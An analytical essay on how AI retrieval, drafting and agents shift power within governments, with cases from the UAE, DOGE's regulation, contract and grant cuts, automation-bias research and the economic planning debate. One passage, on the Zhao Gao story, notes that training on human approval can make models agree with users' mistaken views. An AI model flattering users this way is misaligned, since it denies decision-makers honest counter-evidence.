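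Next, the system ranks the 20 documents. A model can read only so much text at once, so the software may cut the lowest-ranked documents short. An audit in 18th place could lose its final pages, where the auditors listed their doubts. The minister can't tell whether the document in 21st place was irrelevant or scored just a thousandth of a point less than the 20th.

The model then summarises about 200 pages. A line such as "Most inspectors supported closure" may be accurate but omit that the only two who visited in winter opposed it. The model next drafts three options, which are to close 40 schools, close 80, or close 80 over five years. The minister can approve any of these with a signature. The minister is also free to ask for a fourth, such as keeping the schools open and sharing head teachers between them, but would have to think of it and find someone to estimate its cost.

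Finally, the system predicts what each option would do. As with a tax forecast, the minister may see only the total and not the assumptions behind it.

Civil servants have always filtered, summarised and steered in these ways, but a minister can question the official who wrote a briefing, and a colleague who disagrees can speak up. A minister can question a model too, though its explanation for leaving out a letter may be unrelated to how the retrieval software scored it. However, software can keep a complete list of the documents it rejected, with their scores, which is a more precise record than most officials could give of what they left out. An auditor can also run the question again in different words.

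### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that governing power can move into this layer of software while formal authority stays where it was. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information a decision depends on. The two can separate without anyone seizing power. If checking a polished draft takes far longer than approving it, a busy official has good reason to approve it, and influence passes to whoever or whatever produces the drafts.

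Niu's argument relies on three episodes from Chinese imperial history. In one, from the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest became too frightened to contradict him. Niu compares this to training language models on human approval, which can teach them to agree with a user's mistaken views. A minister who asks a model to assess "my plan" may therefore receive less counter-evidence than one who asks neutrally.

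The Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than their bureaucracy could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The messengers came to decide which reports arrived first. A report of famine that arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign could not influence that decision. Retrieval and ranking software is in a similar position because it determines which documents officials see first.

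The Ming example bears most directly on the concentration of power, because removing a rival left the emperors dependent on the secretaries who drafted their replies. In 1380 the dynasty's founder abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself, but one man could not read everything the provinces sent. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a suggested reply to each document. The emperor could always write his own answer in red ink, but the dynasty's official history records that he approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

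These stories make the mechanism plausible, but Niu chose them because they illustrate it, so they cannot show how common it is. The paper's statistical test uses data from ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 to compare each country's United Nations score for online public services with whether any incident there was recorded the following year in the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures. Niu expected fewer recorded failures in countries with more digitised governments, because their systems would absorb problems before the public noticed.

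The results weakly support this. On the UN's scale of 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. But the standard error was half the size of the estimate (0.498 against −1.004), so the result was significant only at the 10% level. In a second model, the same rise went with a near-halving of the odds. That result was significant at the 5% level, but it was based on just 48 observations from six countries. The score had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per head.

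The main problem is that the test measures something else, which more data would not fix. The database includes failures by private companies, and the UN score measures online public services, which may be a poor indicator of who writes a minister's briefings. Niu also concedes that a government that fixes its mistakes early would leave the same record of few failures as one that conceals them. The paper's modern examples, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, show harm building up for years in highly digitised states. In the Dutch case, the tax authority's risk model used dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials with the formal power to review a flagged family's file rarely overcame the presumption of guilt. However, neither system retrieved documents or drafted options for a leader.

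The comparison with a chancellor is also weak because Zhao Gao had ambitions of his own, while retrieval software can influence a decision without having any. The people who choose its sources, write its instructions and set its cut-offs largely control that influence. The leader may lose control, as Niu fears, if these people work for a supplier or a distant department. But if they work in the leader's own office, the leader gains influence over ministries that used to prepare their own advice.

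### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, is building this layer at the centre of its government. Its Cabinet drafts federal laws. The Federal National Council, an assembly, debates them and can propose amendments but cannot block them.

In April 2025 the UAE Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office in its secretariat. The office is to link federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services in a single database, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. AI will track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy, compare them with legislation abroad and regularly suggest changes. The following month, the secretariat told officials that it planned to simulate a rule's impact before the government issues it, and to enforce rules immediately through direct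 connections to government databases, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). Human legislators would approve and issue every regulation.

#### The 70% figure

News reports often repeat a forecast as fact when they say this system makes lawmaking 70% faster. The original announcement said it "will accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent". Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter that says it writes with the help of AI, later described the 70% as the result of trials in early 2025. But the Cabinet created the office only in April of that year, and in January 2026 the Cabinet's secretary-general was still describing the system as under development, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The official announcements give no baseline for the 70% and no count of laws drafted,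 and there appears to be no independent measurement.

How much time AI saves overall depends on which stages of lawmaking it speeds up. If a law takes ten months and research and drafting account for four of them, cutting the time spent on those tasks by 70% saves 2.8 months, or 28% of the total. To save 70% overall, the government would have to shorten other stages too, such as consultation and review.

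#### Advice to the Cabinet

Al Hammadi told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". Her secretariat published a white paper there with Presight, an Emirati AI company, and the consultancy PwC. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) says the white paper proposes a "digital twin", a live copy of the country's laws that would suggest amendments and connect to enforcement and the courts, with people deciding at every critical point. The white paper prioritises coherent law over faster lawmaking. But Marie Chowdhry, a Dubai lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, expects rules to change more often and the authorities to monitor businesses in real time.

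The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reports that the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the Cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026 and also advise federal boards. In September 2026 the Cabinet launched a more elaborate system. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse each proposal, estimate its financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and recommend what to do. They also track whether ministries carry out the Cabinet's decisions.

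The advisers draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". Whoever approves that set controls what information the advisers can retrieve for the entire Cabinet, but the announcement does not name the approver. At the same meeting, ministers approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions with the support of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The government said this would happen "within a governed framework" but did not explain what the agents could do before a minister agreed.

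#### Agents across half of government

In April 2026 the government gave itself two years to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister speaks of "autonomous execution and decision-making" and of models that can act "without human intervention". This is hard to reconcile with Al Hammadi's assurance in Davos, unless the government intends to leave only the larger decisions to people.

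Under the same plan, the government will assess ministers and directors on how quickly they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to hurry. A minister who suspends a faulty agent may protect the public but receive a worse assessment. The Cabinet also approved a policy of collecting data once and sharing it among federal bodies, local governments and the private sector, which would give agents more records to use.

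The first four agents, launched in May, are modest by comparison. They help staff with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. The government has also begun training 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Middle East AI News reported that 50 federal bodies started 90-day projects in June to build their own agents, and that a later part of the programme extends AI to policymaking under the slogan "human leads, AI enables".

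The UAE's AI and Development Council, a committee of ministers, now reviews draft laws and policies before they reach the Cabinet and also supervises the spread of AI through the government, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. These two jobs could conflict. In September the council's chairman said that AI agents should help "to shape policies and decisions", according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026).

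On 25 November the Cabinet unveiled FedAI, the shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Seventeen partners have joined, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026).

Almost everything known about the programme comes from the government that runs it. The government has published figures for digital transactions (308 million in 2025) and customer satisfaction (92% for priority services), but these are little help in judging how often an agent makes a mistake or a person overrules one. The case for the legal database is sensible, since the secretariat says the country's rules have multiplied and sometimes overlap. The federal executive already faced few outside checks, so the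 programme is more likely to shift power within it, from the ministries to the Cabinet's secretariat, whose software will assess their proposals.

### Repealing and drafting rules in the United States

American agencies write detailed regulations under powers that Congress gives them. To make or repeal one, an agency must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons for its decision. AI can speed up this process by finding rules to repeal and writing the proposals.

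The Washington Post reported the most ambitious plan for repeal in *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* (2025). According to a presentation the newspaper obtained, the Department of Government Efficiency wanted a model to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those that no statute required. It expected agencies could drop about 100,000 of them. Staff would review the model's choices. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules, and an employee there told the newspaper that it had made several errors, including misreading correctly worded regulations. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

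The question put to the model matters more here than the model's error rate. Congress often allows an agency to regulate without ordering it to, so a valuable safety rule can be lawful without being "required". Even a perfectly accurate model would list that rule for elimination. Officials who wanted to keep it would then have to argue for taking it off the list, against a target of 100,000 cuts.

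Officials at the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write new rules. *Government by AI?* (2026), by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, described the plan using internal records and interviews with staff. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than about 20 minutes and that the rules needed to be "good enough", not perfect. The department had already used AI on an aviation rule it had not yet published. Some staff objected that the department's rules keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding, and that a plausible draft could contain errors only an expert would notice.

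If AI lets an agency draft ten rules in the time that one used to take, the engineers, companies and campaigners who respond to proposals have ten to read in the same comment period. They can use AI too, but they still need someone who understands brakes to find a subtle mistake in a braking standard.

### Cancelling contracts and grants

The US Department of Veterans Affairs used AI in early 2025 to find contracts it could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). Sahil Lavingia, an engineer working for DOGE, had instructed a model to label a contract "munchable" if, among other things, the department's own employees could do the work, but the model had no information about their abilities. It also read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued roughly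 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The department said its staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything, and the review evidently removed many entries, since far fewer contracts were cancelled. ProPublica found that the department had ended at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output.

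#### The humanities grants

The record is fuller for the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and culture, because people who lost their grants sued. In early April 2025 the agency ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes this as the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

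Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports that two DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, directed the cuts and later testified about them. They used ChatGPT to identify grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The prompt asked whether a grant related "at all" to DEI and called for a yes or no with a very short explanation. The Miami Herald reported that one of the men admitted he had not defined DEI for the model and did not know how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT's answers went into a spreadsheet beside recommendations from the agency's staff.

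The phrase "at all" sets a very low threshold. According to the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, the model flagged studies of ancient Jewish texts, the persecution of Uyghurs in China and the plastics industry. The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, looked at the results and told DOGE that many of the explanations "mischaracterized" the grants. But he wrote that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects", and then formally cancelled the grants.

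On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs. The SDNY Blog reported that she found DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end, though no statute gave them that authority. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* quotes her calling the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) explains that her order reinstated the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere.

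The case resembles Niu's argument in that one person signed while others decided, but the software didn't shift the power to decide. McDonald saw the mistakes, said so, and gave way because he believed that DOGE had the authority. ChatGPT reduced the work involved, letting a few outsiders produce a reason for cancelling each grant without reading the applications or relying on the agency's experts. The legal violations would have been the same if they had written the reasons themselves. The court stopped them, but 13 months after the cancellations, a long wait for a scholar or a small museum.

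### Does human review catch mistakes?

Nearly every system described here depends on a person to catch the model's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, could make that person useless. In the classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which Niu cites, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it.

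Evidence from public decisions is more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, in which people decided on teachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction about each teacher, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. In none of the experiments did people follow the algorithm more than the expert.

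However, participants in the second experiment were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from software or from a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, reviewers may become less careful again as memories of it fade.

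There is also evidence from real rather than hypothetical cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though nobody had told them about the fault. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points.

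Reviewers can also make little use of advice, whether it is good or bad. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose which of about 1,900 criminal cases would come to the judge with a risk assessment. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) found that the assessments had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A further analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, concluded that the assessments did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

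Allegheny's staff had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had spoken to the caller, could look at the family's records and were free to disagree with the score. A caseworker who receives only a finished draft has much less to compare it with. A reviewer who must approve 200 drafts in an eight-hour day also has only 2.4 minutes for each. If 5% of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer notices half of those, the reviewer still approves five wrong decisions a day.

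Most of these experiments used scores, which are easier to distrust than a well-written page. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American lawyer filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Niu also cites a 2024 test in which specialised legal research tools, built on retrieval, gave false information in 17% to 33% of their answers. Current models are more accurate, which could make reviewers less vigilant. If only one draft in 500 contains a serious mistake, a reviewer may approve hundreds of sound drafts before reaching the flawed one.

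### The case for consistency and speed

Human judges can decide similar cases very differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag examined American asylum rulings and found that, in the same Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and 88% with another. Differences between the applicants cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. An algorithm with fixed rules would treat identical applications identically, and a government could test it on thousands of past cases before using it.

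Better predictions could also spare people harm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York bail cases, where judges must predict whether a defendant will return to court. They estimated that it could cut the number of defendants held in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. These estimates come from simulations in which judges follow the algorithm. In the Dane County experiment, giving judges a different tool did not achieve similar results.

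Faster decisions benefit people waiting for a pension or a permit. For some tasks, officials can also check the quality of the AI's work directly. The British government used more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures to test a tool that sorts consultation responses by theme. It reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials working by hand. An official can open the replies under any theme and see whether they belong there.

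It is hard to know how many governments have secured these benefits. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office in which 37% of 87 public bodies said they had deployed AI, while about 70% were testing or planning it. In the Netherlands, only 5% of the AI systems that public bodies reported to auditors appeared in the public register.

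Consistency also means that a mistake can affect more people. A harsh judge in Miami affects only the applicants who come before that judge, and a colleague may decide a similar case differently, so lawyers can see that something is wrong. Equally harsh software treats everyone the same way, leaving no lenient rulings for comparison. Once someone finds the error, though, a government can correct it everywhere at once and, if it kept the records, reopen every affected case.

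## Directing an economy with data and models

Software that drafts a rule or scores a claim handles one decision at a time, but an economy runs on millions of interdependent decisions. A bakery's flour order affects a mill, a farm and a haulier. In most countries, firms and households make these decisions, and the government influences them through taxes, permits, loans and subsidies. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central government could make them well itself, and AI has revived the argument. A government could also use the data collected for planning to pressure particular firms, which would be far easier than successfully planning the whole economy.

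### Hayek's knowledge problem

The economist Ludwig von Mises began the argument by reasoning that if the state owned every factory and all the land, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no real prices. Planners could not then tell whether a railway was a better use of steel than a bridge. Other economists replied that a planning board could set prices itself. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek answered that planners would have more trouble getting the knowledge they needed than doing the calculations. His case rests on four premises.

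Hayek argued that an economy depends largely on local knowledge. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he thought this was a small part of the knowledge an economy uses.

Much local knowledge is hard to write down. Statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may decide whether a delivery is useful. People also know things they cannot explain. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses during a meeting that a borrower is in trouble but cannot list the cues.

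Economic conditions change constantly, and production continues because people adjust every day. For example, one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. A plan based on last month's figures leaves out these adjustments.

People reveal what they want by choosing. Only they know how much one aim matters to them compared with another, and sometimes even they don't know until they see what is on offer. The Cosmos Institute recounts that Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Much of the demand for it arose only once people could buy one.

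In Hayek's view, prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without having to know why.

### Lange's answer

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had proposed in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They would raise a price whenever demand exceeded supply and lower it whenever supply exceeded demand:

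new price = old price + *k* × (demand − supply)

Suppose that at a price *p*, people want 200 − 10*p* loaves and bakers supply 50 + 5*p*. At a price of 6, demand is 140 and supply is 80. If *k* is 0.05, the planners raise the price from 6 to 9, then to 9.75, then to about 9.94. The price approaches 10, where demand and supply both equal 100.

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He thought the market was a slow computing device that overshoots and causes business cycles.

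A computer can find the price of 10 instantly if somebody gives it the numbers 200, 10, 50 and 5. Hayek's objection is that nobody has those numbers. They summarise how thousands of households and bakers would behave at prices they have not yet faced, and they change when a new café opens or a harvest fails. Faster computers therefore answer only part of Hayek's argument. Lange accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners should check their forecasts for consumer goods against what people actually bought. His claim was stronger for long-term investment, where he argued that today's prices are a poor guide to a power station that will open in ten years because they reflect today's conditions.

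Computer scientists have since formalised part of the dispute. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) compares a system in which everyone reports once to a planner with one in which people exchange messages over several rounds. In some situations, using several rounds exponentially reduces the amount of information people have to send. For example, a factory that can combine 20 inputs in any way would have to value more than a million combinations to report fully. If it faces posted prices, it only has to pick one combination, and pick again when prices change. This supports Hayek against a planner who collects reports once. But it supports repeated communication, not private ownership specifically, since Lange's planning board also adjusted its prices in rounds, and an AI system could question firms continuously.

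### Moving local knowledge to the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most developed argument that AI favours central control. They think AI can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can own, and let the headquarters process far more of it at once.

Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, like a chain of cafés. While a manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood stays in her head, the chain as a whole does better if she owns her café. Learning local tastes then raises what she could earn on her own, so she has more reason to make the effort. If cameras, sales records and AI can capture what she knows, the headquarters can take over the decisions and coordinate all the cafés. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total when

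λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number that headquarters can follow. λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that she could achieve alone. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only 20 cafés needs a λ above about 6. If AI lets it follow all 100, a λ above 1.2 is enough.

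Companies have already moved in this direction. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite so that its head office could decide what each one stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' combined market share has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The rise fits their theory, though mergers and cheap imports could also have contributed.

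In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can move the other way. A franchise's headquarters knows about marketing and supply chains, but a café owner who can get that knowledge from AI might no longer need the headquarters. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, gives a reason for that doubt: a company can plan internally only because it can use prices set in outside markets. Walmart's planners know the price of a lorry because other companies also buy lorries. A government that planned everything would have no market prices to use.

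Incentives are a further problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model allows for managers who make less effort when they own less, but not for managers who lie. If a factory could make 120 tonnes a month and its manager expects next year's target to match whatever he reports, he has good reason to report 100. Sensors may reveal the lie, but he can also slow the machines to match his report. *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, published by the free-market site Human Progress, argues more generally that people who fear expropriation or opaque rules withdraw, hoard or barter, which corrupts the data that planners use.

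AI therefore affects Hayek's premises unequally:

| Premise | What AI changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is local | Invoices, sensors and sales records carry much of it to the centre cheaply | People may gain by hiding or distorting what they know |
| Much of it is hard to write down | Models learn some unspoken skills from examples, including driving | Rare situations supply few examples, and someone must decide what to record |
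| Conditions change constantly | A central office can update its picture within minutes | A sudden break with the past makes old data a poor guide |
| Choices reveal what people want | Models can predict many routine purchases | Nobody has yet chosen between products that do not exist |

The first and third premises have weakened most. A central office can now forecast bread sales in every town, perhaps better than local bakers can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the remaining human advantages to shrink as AI improves. This is plausible for skills, but less so for wants that people form by trying things. Simulation has not settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares several planning methods in software, but acknowledges that it does not yet test them on the same discovery problem, and Hayek's defenders consider discovery decisive.

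A government can gain power from the technology without winning this argument. It can leave goods such as bread to the market and direct only bank credit, electricity or imported chips.

### Project Cybersyn

Chile tried to manage part of its economy by computer in the early 1970s. President Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other important industries by the end of 1971, and needed a way to run them. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes what they built.

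The data were production figures from state-controlled factories. Specialists had to study each enterprise, choose which indicators to follow and set a normal range for each indicator. Factories would send daily figures to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that exchange typed messages. The government had 400 unused telex machines in storage, but it could spare time on only one mainframe computer for the project.

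The software, Cyberstride, used Bayesian forecasting, which revises its estimates as new figures arrive. Suppose a cement plant normally makes about 100 tonnes a day and then reports 80. The program would estimate whether this was a one-day anomaly, a lasting drop or the start of a decline. Officials could then concentrate on the factories in trouble instead of reading long monthly reports. The team also began an economic simulator and built a prototype control room, which Allende visited at the end of 1972.

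In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike that threatened to halt the economy. The government extended the telex network to cover the whole country and, by Beer's estimate, sent 2,000 messages a day. Officials used it to find out which roads were open, track their trucks, and send fuel and raw materials where people needed them most. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. Fast messaging between people who knew local conditions provided that help, and the forecasting software and the simulator contributed little.

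Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure the effect using monthly data from 20 sectors and a model of how each should have fared without enough trucks. The strike cut industrial output by roughly 9%, but the four sectors the government had prioritised did better than predicted by an average of 17 index points. The statistical evidence is weak, because a gap that large between priority sectors and the rest would arise about one time in ten even if the system had made no difference. The sectors that did well also had simple supply chains, state ownership and help from the army, any of which could explain some of the result. In food and drink, where coordination was hardest, priority status made no measurable difference.

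Historians disagree about how much Cybersyn mattered. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) argues that it was mainly a branding success. The full system was never finished, and a military coup ended the project and Allende's government in September 1973. It is also unclear whether the finished system would have centralised power. Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, records that Allende asked for a decentralised system in which workers took part, but the design connected every nationalised firm to a computer in the capital. Flores came to think that Cybersyn could not cope with inflation, a lack of foreign credit or black-market hoarding. Hoarding illustrates Hayek's difficulty because hoarders do not report their stocks.

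### China's economic data

Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that access to data would let the planned economy grow. China's government has since built much of the administration that such planning would require. In October 2023 it opened a National Data Administration under the National Development and Reform Commission, the successor to the state planning commission. The agency's plan for 2024 to 2026 promotes shared data in 12 fields, including manufacturing, farming and finance. Under regulations in force since August 2025, government departments must share data and should not ask companies for information that another department can supply.

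The tax authority has some of the most useful records. It extended fully digital invoices to the whole country in December 2024, so officials can see sales between businesses soon after they happen. Since 2025, online platforms have also had to report their sellers' identities and incomes. Daron Acemoglu warned in Project Syndicate that AI may concentrate information in a few large companies. If he is right, a government could obtain much local knowledge by ordering a handful of firms to share it.

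In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, also issued guidelines that aim for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key areas, including public administration, by 2027. This target doesn't show that officials now allocate resources better, and market prices still guide most production in China.

Research on Chinese statistics gives better evidence of what joined-up data can do for a central government. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Wei Chen and colleagues explain that local governments, which collect the figures, are rewarded for meeting growth targets and so have a reason to exaggerate. The researchers recalculated output from records of value-added tax, a tax on each stage of production, and estimated that growth between 2008 and 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official figure. False reporting had survived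 decades of central supervision, as Hayek's defenders would expect, but the tax records exposed it because a firm loses money by paying tax on sales it never made. A central government with live invoice data can depend less on provincial officials, whose control of information has long been one of the practical limits on Beijing's power.

### Mapping supply chains

Governments elsewhere often know little about how firms depend on one another. During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Department of Commerce had to ask companies about their stocks and orders. It learned that manufacturers' median supply of important chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five. The department had warned that it might compel companies to answer, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still withheld information about individual customers. That information was already in digital form, but TSMC did not want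 to share it.

Governments can avoid such reluctance by using tax records. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Christian Diem and colleagues (2022) used value-added tax data to reconstruct the links between some 90,000 Hungarian firms. They calculated that the failure of any one of 32 firms could affect about 23% of national production. The estimate depends on how easily customers could find another supplier, which the researchers had to assume. A government could use such a map to protect vital firms before a crisis, but the map would also identify the firms whose owners it would be most useful to control.

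Governments can also use export licences to collect information that firms would prefer to keep private. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, shortages had led some foreign carmakers to pause production. The Financial Times reported that officials were asking applicants for details of their operations and confidential lists of customers. Officials could therefore use each application to learn more about who would suffer if they refused the next one. There is no public evidence that they needed AI to do this.

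### Choosing whom to audit

Tax audits offer a direct test of central data against local judgement. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the registration of a trial in Senegal by Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019), notes that inspectors may know things about local firms that no database contains, but that their freedom to choose whom to audit also lets them discriminate. *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), an early paper on the trial, adds that using data to choose could reduce human error and make enforcement more accountable.

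*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, studies the country's annual tax audit programme. Inspectors selected half of the audits, and an algorithm that scored firms' risk by transparent rules selected the other half. The tax authority was 17 or 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, depending on the version of the paper. Those audits also uncovered less evasion, by 47% in one version and 89% in another. They were less cost-effective too, and the results did not support the hope that rules would reduce corruption.

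The algorithm may have performed poorly because inspectors recognised evasion that the data missed, which would support Hayek. Inspectors may also have put less effort into cases they had not chosen. Either way, a ministry that issues a list from the capital still depends on the people who act on it. Senegal's algorithm was also simple and its data were limited, so a richer country with better records could get a different result.

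More advanced methods try to predict what an audit would change, not just how suspicious a firm looks. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, use Pakistani income tax returns to estimate the money an audit would recover, its effect on later tax payments and its cost. Suppose auditing one firm would recover £100,000 but cost £30,000 and reduce the firm's future payments by £40,000, for a net gain of £30,000. Auditing another might recover only £60,000 but cost £10,000 and raise future payments by £20,000, for a net gain of £70,000. A system that ranked audits only by the money recovered would choose the first, despite its smaller net gain.

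Whoever sets the goal of such a system also affects who bears the burden. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), by Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, found that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not use race to select them. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low earners. The researchers calculated that selecting those claimants by total unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, whereas focusing on wrongly claimed credits did. Accuracy is only one test of a selection system, and *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026), a study of property tax in Dakar, Senegal, also considers fairness and whether citizens accept the method.

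### Discretion as political leverage

Most firms need something from the state, such as a building permit, a loan from a public bank or a subsidy, and nearly all can be audited. Officials usually have some discretion over these decisions because no law can cover every case. When separate offices hold that discretion, a minister who wants to punish a company has to persuade each of them. An office that can see all the company's records at once could find where the company is most vulnerable. It might learn that the company's loan is due in March, that its permit expires in April and that one public contract provides half its income. Delaying the renewal of any of these could be formally lawful, and the company would struggle to prove the motive.

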